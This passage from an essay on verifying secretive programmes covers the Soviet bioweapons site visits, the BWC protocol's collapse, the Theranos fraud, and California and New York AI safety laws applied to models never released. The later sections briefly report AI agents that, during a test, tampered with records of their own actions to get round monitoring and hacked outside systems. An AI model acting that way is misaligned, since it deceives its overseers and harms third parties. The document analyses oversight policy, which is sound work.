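It remains unclear why none of the patients was under 24, although children lived in the district. Some documents mention a sheep slaughtered in late March, before the release, but the team found no confirmed diagnosis of anthrax in an animal before 5 April. The study could not establish what the facility had been doing or how the spores got out. Alibek told Frontline, an American documentary series, that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. His account is plausible, but he worked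 for the civilian half of the programme, and Western inspectors had never been allowed into the military facility to check.

### A defector and four visits

By the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had a good deal of intelligence pointing to a Soviet biological weapons programme, but it had not persuaded their leaders to act. In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist from Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme from the inside. Margaret Thatcher and George Bush confronted the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited their experts to visit Biopreparat's institutes.

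David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in every visit, described them in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by VERTIC, a London research centre. The governments first had to agree on which sites the team would see, for how long and under what conditions. Soviet officials used the time this took to clean up the sites and prepare cover stories.

The team visited four institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, near Moscow, the hosts closed off parts of the main building, citing quarantine rules. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, and then senior officials contradicted them. An international agreement allowed only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow, to have the virus. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts passed off test chambers as equipment for agricultural projects.

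Frank Malinoski, a US Army medical researcher on the team, remembered rooms with all the equipment removed. In his Frontline interview, *Frank Malinoski*, he described an empty cold room two storeys high and the vague answers he got when he asked what it had held. The institutes employed thousands of people, but the visitors met perhaps ten to thirty at a site. Some of them boasted in the corridors, away from the tape recorders, about how much more they knew than the Americans.

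Alibek, then known as Kanatjan Alibekov, was one of the hosts and accompanied the visitors to all four institutes. According to Malinoski, he answered questions when he had a safe answer and otherwise replied with rhetoric or not at all. In 1992 he defected to the United States and confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived the visitors.

| Question | What the visits revealed | What insiders revealed |
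|---|---|---|
| Was there a hidden programme? | Huge, heavily guarded sites that did not look built to make medicines for sale | Pasechnik explained what Biopreparat was for and which institutes took part |
| Was the work for attack or defence? | Equipment and research that the hosts said were for defence | Both defectors, who had helped run the work, said it was for attack |
| Were the hosts honest? | Empty rooms, closed doors and a contradiction about smallpox | Alibek confirmed the deception, in which he had taken part |
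| What happened at military sites? | Nothing, because the hosts never opened them | Some information, mostly from people who worked elsewhere |

Kelly thought the visits had confirmed Pasechnik's account but had not produced a "smoking gun". When the interviewer asked Malinoski what proved the Soviet explanation was false, he listed earlier intelligence, Pasechnik's information, and the size of the programme. By comparison, the American defensive programme used two buildings at one army base.

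This reasoning is slightly circular, since the visitors used Pasechnik's account to interpret what they saw and then treated their observations as support for it. It still has some force, because he had described the institutes before the visitors arrived, and they could have found something quite different. But a team that knew nothing about Biopreparat might have left with little more than a suspicion that the institutes had more floor space than they needed.

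### How the three-country process broke down

Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement, known as the Trilateral Agreement, in which Russia said it had ended its offensive research and agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets.

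The first step was a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute in November 1992. Senior Russian academics sat on the commission of inquiry, but according to Kelly they watched while British and American observers asked the questions. The commission concluded that nothing improper was now going on there. The observers considered the inquiry superficial and worried about the work still under way at the institute.

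British and American teams visited four sites in October 1993 and January 1994, with about a day's notice. Three were new to them, and the fourth was Obolensk, which they had first seen in 1991. Two of the new sites shared their grounds with other organisations that interested the visitors. The Russians treated each organisation as a separate site, and would let the visitors into the building next door only if they gave up one of their other visits. At three of the four sites, the teams still found evidence of weapons-related work done after the convention took effect in 1975.

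Russia also demanded visits in return, which helped turn an investigation of one country's programme into an exchange between equals. Soviet experts had already toured four American sites in December 1991. They saw the decaying remains of a programme the United States had ended in 1969, and claimed it was only in storage. In February 1994 the Russians asked to see two plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene. They also visited Evans Medical in Liverpool, which they suspected of producing anthrax. It had actually packaged a vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. With help from government advisers, the company gave the Russians the access they asked for and showed that it had done nothing wrong.

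Military sites were a bigger obstacle because Russia would not open them. Kelly regarded Biopreparat as only a peripheral part of the programme that gave the military side respectability and expertise. In 1994 Britain and the United States gave Russia a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes. Russia responded six months later with a presentation that the British and Americans found badly incomplete. Russia also wanted rules limiting visits to two days and requiring both sides to agree on the purpose of each visit.

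Neither side formally ended the process. Western governments had other business with Russia that was more likely to succeed, such as managing the aftermath of the Soviet collapse, and they gradually stopped pressing. The last step was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, to which the US secretary of state did not reply.

### Why the convention still has no inspectors

CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the convention prohibits all relevant items unless a country holds them for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, so an inspector who finds it has to judge what the owner intends. In 1991 the Soviet hosts had a peaceful explanation for nearly everything. According to *Verifying the BWC* (2023), a primer by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), countries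 have not agreed on what verifying the treaty would mean.

In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations of relevant facilities, routine visits, and investigations of suspected violations. The talks failed in the summer of 2001, as Whitehair and Brugger describe in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that his government could not support the draft, even with changes.

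*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) pointed out that Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors can work from a list, because relatively few plants can make the key ingredients. But thousands or even tens of thousands of American facilities might be relevant to biological weapons, and they open, close and move all the time. Countries would declare only some of their relevant facilities, and inspectors would visit only some of those.

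A formula makes the objection clearer. Let d be the share of relevant facilities that a country declares, v the share of declared facilities that inspectors visit each year, and q the chance that a visitor recognises a violation. If a violation is equally likely at any facility, then

P(inspectors catch it in a given year) = d × v × q

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 relevant facilities, declares 500 of them and receives 50 visits a year. If a visitor recognises a violation one time in ten, the chance of catching a violation at a randomly chosen facility in a given year is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,000. A government that wanted to cheat would put its weapons work in one of the 9,500 undeclared facilities, reducing the chance to almost nothing. Mahley added that most visits would take place in open countries that were unlikely to cheat.

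He also thought the visits could do harm. A plant's total capacity reveals the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment may reveal why it is more efficient than a competitor's. The draft allowed a company to conceal things or refuse to answer questions, but a rival or a hostile government might then accuse it of hiding weapons, and it could clear its name only by revealing its trade secrets. Mahley worried that inspectors would expose American biodefence research in the same way. Kelly thought the drug industry's reaction to the Pfizer visits was one cause of the American decision.

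Supporters of the protocol wanted declarations, visits and investigations to work together, so that a government considering a secret programme could never be sure of keeping it hidden. They did not expect routine visits to catch a violator in the act. But an intelligence agency could compare a declaration with what it already knew, and a defector could tell investigators where to go. Two weeks before Mahley's announcement, he and the former US ambassador James Leonard both testified at a congressional hearing, recorded in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). Leonard agreed that the protocol was imperfect but argued that completing it would make the United States safer.

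The experience of 1991 supports Mahley's case against routine visits. Experts who had a defector's help and knew exactly which buildings to look at still found no conclusive evidence, so q would probably be low for inspectors without such help. His case against investigating a specific event is weaker. The Sverdlovsk study used evidence from outside the facility to settle a question that had divided experts for over a decade. The Bush administration seems to have accepted part of this point, because in November 2001 it proposed international investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks. Under its proposal, however, the suspected country would have kept control of the area.

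The United States also kept some of its biodefence work secret. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three projects that the government had left out of its annual declarations under the convention. Officials said the work was defensive and legal, but some experts thought it violated the convention. Critics suspected the government had rejected the protocol to avoid scrutiny of such work. The officials may well have been right, but outsiders again had to take a government's word for the purpose of secret research.

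The United States does not deserve all the blame for the failure. Jenni Rissanen, in the same VERTIC yearbook, lists China, Cuba, Iran, Indonesia, Libya and Pakistan among the countries that had resisted moving to the compromise text in 2001. The talks might have collapsed even if Washington had accepted that text. Less than two hours before a conference was due to end that December, the United States proposed abolishing the negotiating group, and delegates suspended the meeting for a year.

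Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when governments set up a working group to strengthen the convention. In February 2026, CBW Events reported a clear consensus that the next review conference, in 2027, should create another group to discuss compliance and verification. The United States wanted this group to concentrate on the convention's first two articles, which ban the weapons and require countries to destroy any they have or convert them to peaceful use. Many other governments wanted a wider scope.

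CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported that by the end of the August session, delegates had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5 percent of the working group's text, including almost all the passages on verification. But an Italian ambassador warned that the whole process could implode if they failed to finish. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) noted that countries remained far apart on controls over the transfer of biological materials and technology, so a dispute about trade could still prevent an agreement on verification.

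The final session opened on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged delegates to reach consensus that week. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that he also reminded them that the convention provides no way to verify compliance. Even if delegates reach consensus, they will have agreed only to more talks about verification, and any inspectors would still be years away.

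### Visits by appointment

A host who knows when visitors are coming can empty a room, choose which staff they meet and rehearse the answers. Such a visit may leave outsiders worse informed than no visit, because they gain confidence without gaining better evidence. The doctors' presentation in 1988 partly misled some very capable scientists in this way, and the 1992 commission cleared Pasechnik's old institute. The January 1991 team avoided being misled mainly because Pasechnik had told it what to look for.

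Soviet officials could not script a defector's testimony or alter weather records in Colorado. They confiscated the hospital files, but the gravestones and the families' memories remained. These sources had serious limits. The wind records were of little use until investigators knew where the victims had been, and they could not find that out until they were allowed into the city, 13 years after the deaths. Investigators also cannot count on a defector, and nobody knows how many secret programmes have never had one.

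METR and Redwood Research faced a milder version of this difficulty when they studied OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI chose which week of records they would see. But Soviet officials were hiding a treaty breach that honest answers would have exposed, while a closed AI lab that turns inspectors away may only be protecting research it has every right to keep private, as Pfizer was. If innocent companies refuse access about as often as guilty ones, an outsider can learn almost nothing about safety from a refusal. *Managed access*, which lets a host shield unrelated secrets during an inspection, is meant to give innocent hosts less reason to refuse. Russia used such limits to obstruct its visitors, and Kelly warned that abusing them creates further suspicion.

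AI researchers can also resign and speak publicly without fleeing their country, although their contracts and the law may still discourage them. However, a failure inside an AI lab may leave traces only in the company's own logs, whereas the anthrax that drifted out of the Sverdlovsk facility left evidence across 50 kilometres of countryside. An investigator arriving at the lab years later would depend on the company having kept those logs.

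## Theranos: secrecy under commercial pressure

The American weapons plants and Biopreparat were both secret and free of market pressure, so their records cannot show what secrecy does by itself. Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company founded by Elizabeth Holmes in 2003, was also secretive, but it had paying patients, a national pharmacy chain as a partner and investors who wanted a return. It still made a false claim about its main product for years before the public found out.

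### The claim and the machines

Theranos said it could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, faster, more cheaply and more accurately than laboratories that draw tubes of blood from a vein. In a complaint against the company's president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the SEC (2018) alleged that he and Holmes told executives of the pharmacy chain Walgreens that one desktop machine could do about 90 percent of what a large central laboratory does. Walgreens signed a contract with Theranos in July 2010.

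That machine, the miniLab, never tested a patient's blood. In the summer of 2013 it was still not ready, and the launch in Walgreens stores was weeks away. Theranos fell back on an older device, the Edison, which could perform only one kind of test, and its engineers spent two months adapting other manufacturers' machines to accept tiny samples. According to the SEC, the menu of more than 200 tests divided up like this:

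| Where Theranos ran the test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| On the Edison | 12 at most |
| On other makers' machines, modified for finger-prick samples | About 50 to 60 |
| On other makers' standard machines, or at outside laboratories | More than 100 |

Even the twelve Edison tests were unreliable. Former employees testified that the Edison consistently failed its quality checks, according to *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), the appeals-court opinion that upheld the fraud convictions of Holmes and Balwani. One patient testified that Theranos had told her she had HIV, and two later tests showed that she did not.

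Commercial pressure seems to have made the deception worse. In November 2013 Balwani told Holmes that the company had $15 million in cash. It was spending up to $2 million a week, so it had perhaps eight weeks left. The launch helped bring in money when Walgreens agreed at the end of that year to pay part of a $100 million fee early. With a patient backer, Holmes could have kept developing the miniLab without selling anything, which is roughly what Safe Superintelligence's founders say insulation from commercial pressure is for.

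### Why the claim went unchecked

Theranos published almost nothing about its devices. The SEC alleged that Balwani had laboratory staff use code names for other companies' machines so that even colleagues would not know about the machines. Holmes testified at her trial that Theranos's changes to those machines were trade secrets. The SEC also alleged that she and Balwani told investors that Theranos built all its own analysers. Protecting trade secrets could justify hiding how the engineers had altered a machine, but not telling investors this.

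KFF Health News' *Theranos CEO To Be Barred From Company* noted that the board members' reputations lent the company credibility. They included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and a general, James Mattis, none of whom could judge a blood test. According to the summary of his court testimony in Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *James Mattis Testimony & Transcripts*, Mattis proposed a side-by-side military trial while still in uniform. This was the right check, but the military did not complete it during his command. He joined the board anyway after retiring and invested about $85,000, relying at first mainly on Holmes for information.

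Regulation also left a gap. A company that sells a blood test to other laboratories needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For decades the agency mostly did not require this for *laboratory-developed tests*, which a single laboratory both designs and uses. (It adopted a rule in 2024 to end the exception, but a federal court struck the rule down in 2025.) Theranos transported samples from the stores to its own laboratories and said that its tests qualified as laboratory-developed. The SEC alleged that FDA officials disagreed in meetings and letters from late 2013 onwards, and that Holmes and Balwani kept telling investors, who had no access to those letters, that the company was seeking approval voluntarily.

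The exception applied only because the machine stayed in its manufacturer's building. Unreleased AI models escape much scrutiny for a similar reason.

A second agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), oversees how well laboratories work, partly through proficiency testing. In these tests, a laboratory analyses samples from an outside body that already knows the right answers. Mark Pandori, a former laboratory director at Theranos, testified that staff ran these samples on other makers' machines but ran patients' blood on the Edison. The good results that the regulator received therefore did not come from the Edison. Testers who see only the public version of an AI model have the same problem.

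### What Walgreens and the investors received

Walgreens asked for a proper test. In the spring of 2011 Holmes took a machine and binders of data to Johns Hopkins University, where a scientist told her that his researchers needed the device in their own laboratory to verify it for Walgreens, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in California Healthline's *Beginning Days Of Walgreens-Theranos Partnership In The Spotlight*. Fortune (2016) reported that Theranos never delivered one. Walgreens eventually got a prototype, but it gave results such as "high" or "low" instead of numbers, so they were hard to compare with those of ordinary tests. In 2012 two Walgreens executives visited Theranos with Paul Rust, a retired executive of the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics. Rust told the *Journal*, as relayed by Fierce Biotech, that he saw results but "was never allowed to go into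 the lab", and that the Walgreens people had not been inside either.

Walgreens went ahead because it feared Theranos would sign with a competitor, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Where the Walgreens-Theranos partnership went wrong*. The supermarket chain Safeway was also warned. Axios' *Theranos trial reveals investors' questionable due diligence* (2021) reported that the Johns Hopkins experts had told Safeway's chief executive, Steve Burd, that they had not been able to keep the machine.

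Investors typically got a meeting with Holmes, a demonstration and a binder. In the demonstrations, visitors gave blood beside a Theranos machine. The machine then ran a "null protocol", a program that tested nothing, while staff secretly ran some of the samples on other makers' equipment. Some investors tried the service by taking a doctor's order to a Walgreens store. The SEC alleged that Holmes had staff remove from those orders any test that Theranos could not do from a finger-prick. The binder held press articles based on interviews with Holmes, and forecasts of more than $100 million in revenue for 2014, when actual revenue was a little over $100,000.

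Partner Fund Management, a San Francisco firm, invested $96.1 million in Theranos in February 2014 after two months of due diligence. Fortune (2016) reported that the firm later sued, alleging that Holmes and Balwani had lied to it. More weeks of the same checks would probably not have helped, because the people it was dealing with controlled nearly everything it saw.

The buyers also relied on each other's judgment. Investors took the Walgreens contract as a sign that the technology was ready. Walgreens had reports that Holmes described as independent validation by three drug companies, and she admitted at trial that she had put the companies' logos on them herself. Pfizer, one of the three, had found Theranos's answers to technical questions evasive and had no meaningful dealings with it after 2008. A phone call to Pfizer might have exposed the problem, but Pfizer had no reason to volunteer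 its opinion, and each buyer assumed that someone better informed had already checked the technology. Others could make the same assumption about Safe Superintelligence because Nvidia has access to its research.

Holmes's lawyers argued that she had been open about the company and that investors had not listened. Walgreens and Safeway did ignore plain warnings, but their carelessness does not explain the logos or the null protocol.

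### How it came out

John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, made the first public challenge to Theranos without inside information. On 5 January 2015, he searched PubMed, the main database of medical research, and found two articles with Theranos employees among the authors, both on unrelated subjects. In *Stealth research*, published that February, Ioannidis (2015) asked whether biomedical innovation was happening outside the peer-reviewed literature. The title became the name for work that companies promote but do not submit to other scientists. His search showed only that outsiders had no evidence about whether Theranos's machines worked.

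Theranos's lawyers pressed him to recant, saying that the company was successfully obtaining FDA approval, according to The Stanford Daily. The FDA did clear one test, for a herpes virus, in July 2015. That clearance verified a very small part of the claim, but a hurried reader could easily have thought it verified more.

Two junior employees already knew that Theranos's machines often failed their accuracy checks, which Ioannidis could not have known. One of them, Erika Cheung, joined as a laboratory associate in October 2013 and ran *quality controls*, in which staff test a sample whose value they already know. A machine failed if its result was more than two standard deviations from that value. *Startup Ethics* describes an Edison failing twice before a vitamin D test. A colleague from research deleted two data points as outliers, tested the patient's sample and sent out the result. Cheung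 testified that this happened often and that nobody had defined an outlier. She put the failure rate across the system at about one in four.

Cheung's evidence had limits. She agreed on cross-examination that she had mostly compiled data for others to analyse, and that the laboratory could not release results while a failure was unresolved, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Erika Cheung Testimony & Transcripts*. But she had watched colleagues resolve failures by deleting numbers, which no visitor could have seen.

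Tyler Shultz, George Shultz's grandson, had seen Edisons and standard machines give different results for the same samples. In 2014 he wrote under a false name to New York State's health department, which told him that the company's handling of proficiency tests, as he described it, amounted to cheating. He complained to Holmes and resigned. His grandfather sided with the company at first, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. Cheung left around the same time, after Balwani questioned her qualifications and told her to process samples without asking questions. She later reported her concerns to CMS.

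John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* had several inside sources and could check their accounts against one another. He also bought tests from Theranos in Arizona and compared his results with those of an ordinary laboratory, as he describes in his book *Bad Blood*. His first article, in October 2015, reported that the Edison handled only a small fraction of the tests Theranos sold. But Theranos still held the quality records, so its denials were difficult to disprove from outside.

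CMS could demand those records. Its inspectors arrived unannounced in late 2015, unlike the experts who visited the Soviet institutes by arrangement. The inspectors found quality failures on both the Edison and the modified machines. In January 2016 the agency said that practices at the laboratory in Newark, California, posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety". Walgreens stopped sending samples there the next day, according to Fortune (2016). Walgreens took several more months to end the partnership, reportedly because it feared that Theranos would sue (MD+DI, *Theranos' Problems Get Even Worse*).

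The most damning analysis came from Theranos itself, under pressure from CMS. Kingshuk Das, a laboratory director whom Holmes hired in March 2016 to respond to the inspectors, reviewed two years of quality data that the company already had on file. He concluded that every Edison result might have affected a patient and that the device was "unsuitable for clinical use". The company voided two years of Edison results and sent out tens of thousands of corrected reports, according to press accounts quoted in *Update on Theranos* (Peng, 2016).

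Prosecutors added private messages, accounts and sworn testimony, which showed what Holmes and Balwani knew when they made their claims. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes on four counts of defrauding investors, acquitted her of defrauding patients and could not agree on three other counts. Another jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts. The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to repay $452 million. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge* reported that the Supreme Court has since refused to hear Balwani's appeal.

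The dates support the hypothesis that markets expose false claims. Theranos spent ten years without selling tests to the public, and nobody exposed it in that time, although Pfizer had its doubts. Carreyrou's article appeared 25 months after the launch. Selling tests meant handling patients' samples, which gave Cheung something to be alarmed about, produced odd results that doctors could question, and brought in an agency with a right to enter the laboratory. This is one case, and the boldest public claims date from the launch too, so there was also more to expose. Still, I think it is fair to say that secrecy slowed the customers' discovery and did not prevent it. <br>

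### Other health companies that publish little

Ioannidis wanted to know whether Theranos was an exception. In 2019 he, Ioana Cristea and Eli Cahan published a study of 47 health "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. Eighteen were still private, and 29 had "exited" by being sold or listing their shares. Muoio explains the method in *Most digital health unicorns lack peer-reviewed research data*.

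The three researchers took the companies from a commercial list, searched PubMed for papers the companies had co-authored, and counted a paper as highly cited if it had at least 50 citations.

| | Still private (18) | Exited (29) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 425 | 413 |
| Highly cited papers | 34 (8 percent) | 47 (11 percent) |
| Companies with no highly cited paper | 10 | 12 |
| Companies with no papers at all | 3 | 5 |

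Two companies, 23andMe and Adaptive Biotechnologies, wrote 196 of the 425 papers in the first column, according to Healthcare Dive. The other sixteen companies averaged about 14 each.

The study found no significant link between a company's valuation and its publications. *Voice is the New Blood*, a paper on start-ups that diagnose illness from speech, cites this as showing that publishing does not affect valuation at all. That goes too far, because a sample of 47 could easily miss a moderate effect. But the result gives no sign that investors were paying extra for published evidence.

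None of these numbers shows whether a product worked. Citations take years to accumulate, so recent papers have few however good they are. Some of the papers also had little to do with the company's main product. Three of the companies with few or no papers, Oscar Health, Clover Health and Zocdoc, sell insurance or book doctors' appointments, and it is not obvious what they should have published. Racquel Bracken, an investor at Venrock, told *Forbes* that the choice of companies favoured technology too heavily. Cahan replied that fewer than a third were digital health companies.

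Two of the exited companies show that publication and success are only loosely connected. According to Telecare Aware's *Where's the evidence?*, AbbVie paid about $10 billion for Stemcentrx, which had 16 papers, one of them highly cited, but whose cancer drug then failed in a late-stage trial. AstraZeneca bought Acerta Pharma for about $7 billion and later admitted that Acerta had falsified some preclinical data. Yet regulators went on to approve Acerta's leukaemia drug based on trials in patients, and doctors still prescribe it.

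### Secretive companies that are honest

Most biotechnology companies that keep quiet are protecting an idea from competitors. A rough calculation shows how little their silence reveals. Suppose that 5 companies in 100 are frauds and that none of the 5 has a highly cited paper. In the 2019 sample, 22 of 47 companies had none, so suppose that the same share of the 95 honest companies, about 45, have none either. Then

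P(fraud | no highly cited paper) = 5 / (5 + 45) = 0.10

The 5 percent is invented, but for any small starting figure, a company's silence at most roughly doubles the probability that it is dishonest. At 5 percent, nine in ten silent companies are still honest. Treating every secretive AI lab as another Theranos would therefore be a mistake.

Drug companies can also keep secrets and still be checked. In the United States, a company must send the FDA its laboratory results and trial plan before it gives an experimental drug to people. After the trials it submits the full data, and the agency's statisticians can redo the analysis patient by patient. Inspectors visit factories and some of the hospitals that ran the trials. Competitors see little of this, and the company cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it. Because the company runs its own trials, this falls a little short of verification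 in the strict sense, but reviewers who can reanalyse raw data and inspect the sites are far harder to fool than an investor who has only a binder of company documents.

Nina Kjellson, an investor at Canaan Partners, criticized the 2019 study on similar grounds, saying that publications are only "one small piece" of what makes private research rigorous. Cristea, Cahan and Ioannidis had already argued in the study that confidential sharing with investors or regulators "cannot replace more open scrutiny by the scientific community". Their example was Intarcia Therapeutics, which did not disclose why the FDA had turned down its diabetes implant or how it would respond. Confidential review kept the implant off the market, which is what matters most to patients, but other researchers learned nothing from the refusal. The study also groups investors with regulators, although Partner Fund Management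 could only decline to invest, whereas the FDA can demand the data and forbid the sale.

### Blood tests and catastrophes

Johns Hopkins researchers could have tested the Edison's accuracy without knowing how it worked. They could have split each blood sample, run half on the Edison and half on a standard machine, and compared the results within days. The standard machine is a *reference method*, a trusted way to get the right answer, and it lets outsiders check a claim without learning any trade secrets.

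Such a check also needs few samples. If a sound machine's errors follow a bell curve, it fails a two-standard-deviation control about 5 percent of the time, or twice in 40 runs. At Cheung's rate of one in four, an Edison would fail about ten times in 40 runs. The chance of a sound machine failing that often or more is roughly 1 in 50,000. Showing that an AI model's serious failures are very rare takes far more tests, by the rule given earlier for clean runs.

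A claim about a future catastrophe can't be checked against a reference method, as a blood test can, and waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens is not an acceptable test. Drug trials are closer to blood tests, because reviewers can count how many patients recover. Some narrower claims about AI do allow a comparison. An outsider can check whether a model finds a known software flaw, or whether a filter blocks a list of forbidden questions, provided the developer supplies the system it actually uses.

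Delay in discovering a false safety claim about AI is also more harmful than the delay was at Theranos, which could void two years of results and let patients retake their tests, although some had already acted on wrong results. Once the tests were on sale, Holmes could withhold a machine from Johns Hopkins but could not stop a reporter in Arizona from buying a test and going to another laboratory the same day. Outsiders cannot check an AI lab's model this way if the lab does not sell access to it.

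## Laws that reach models never sold

Most law on dangerous products applies once a company puts a product on the market. A carmaker can drive an unsafe prototype on its own track for years, and the safety rules for new cars start to matter when it wants to sell one. This works for cars because a prototype on a private track endangers few strangers. But an AI model can harm strangers without leaving its developer's control, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed, and its developer may never sell it.

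Under California's main AI safety law, SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party. New York uses the same definition. Large developers in both states must publish a summary of a new model's risks before deploying it, so a lab that never gives third parties access to its model doesn't have to publish one. Both states therefore added separate duties for internal use.

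### Four texts compared

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is a bill in the US Congress.

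All four use the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model as a rough sign of how dangerous it could be. The two state columns below follow AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The other two columns rely mostly on Kwon and Casper, who read the texts as they stood in January 2026.

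| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | Yes | No |
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations. No revenue test | Developers of models above 10^26 operations. No revenue test |
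| Does internal use count? | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the use is in the EU | Arguably for handing over materials, but not for the ban on unapproved deployment |
| What they report | A safety framework, a summary of internal-use risks every three months, and serious incidents within 15 days | The same, but incidents within 72 hours, plus registration every two years | A safety framework, serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, and a detailed report on each model placed on the market | Code, training data and model weights, on request |
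| Who sees it | The public sees the framework. The state's Office of Emergency Services sees the rest | The public sees the framework and a list of registered developers. A new state office sees the rest | Mainly the EU's AI Office | The Department of Energy |
| Who checks it | Nobody has to | Nobody has to | The AI Office can request more documents | The department would evaluate the models |

A developer in California can submit its quarterly summaries on another "reasonable" schedule just by telling the state in writing, while in New York the state has to agree. Both states exempt the summaries from public-records requests, so a journalist can't obtain them.

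*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues on implementing SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to manage their risks while government bodies verify what they say. Kwon and Casper found no independent means of verification in the law, and its text supports their finding. The state can review reports and its attorney general can sue, but the law does not provide for inspectors to examine models. Singer and colleagues also concede that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

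Other laws have begun to fill this gap. Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026) reported that Illinois would require annual independent audits of the safety practices behind the most advanced models. The governor signed that law in July, according to Northern Public Radio's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). California has also passed two bills that set up a system of state-recognised AI auditors, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

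### What happened when the law met a real incident

The Hugging Face intrusion was an early test of SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reported that the intrusion triggered no duty to disclose. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" explains why. Three of its four branches require death, injury or catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

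The fourth branch covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. It excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The agents tampered with records of their own actions, but during a test. Someone could argue that the exclusion should not apply because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, and the deception was an additional result. Even then, the tampering would qualify only if it greatly raised the risk of catastrophe.

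In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not agents that took over OpenAI's own computers and went no further, which is the kind of incident outsiders are least likely to hear about.

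Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters probably fell outside the reporting rules too, since nobody was hurt. If the company's published framework had promised those filters, their absence could still have violated SB 53, which penalises large developers for failing to follow their own frameworks. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. That exemption would probably cover Anthropic's mistaken rating in February.

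### A lab with a huge model and no revenue

Suppose a lab in California has trained a model using 5 × 10^26 operations. It has raised $8 billion, has no revenue, and lets only its 50 employees use the model. The lab resembles Safe Superintelligence (SSI), except that the training figure is invented.

**SB 53** covers the lab as a "frontier developer" because of the size of its model. But the lab is not a "large frontier developer", since it had no revenue in the previous calendar year and money from investors is not revenue. It does not need to publish a safety framework or send the state quarterly summaries. It must still report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

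The law does not define "gross revenues", so it is unclear whether interest counts. A lab with $8 billion in the bank at 4 percent interest would earn $320 million a year. Even if interest counts, the lab would not reach the $500 million threshold until it held about $12.5 billion. The law also adds in the revenue of *affiliates*, meaning companies that control the lab or that it controls. A minority stake held by Nvidia or Alphabet would not normally amount to control. If Sutskever had accepted Meta's offer, SSI would have had an affiliate with far more than $500 million in revenue, and would have had the full set of duties for a model of this size.

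**The RAISE Act** gives the same result, provided the lab has some link to New York. An earlier version would have treated the lab differently. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the original test combined 10^26 operations with more than $100 million in computing costs, which a lab like this could easily have spent. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the amendments replaced the cost test with the $500 million revenue test. Legislators presumably wanted to spare small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of a company's size if it sells nothing.

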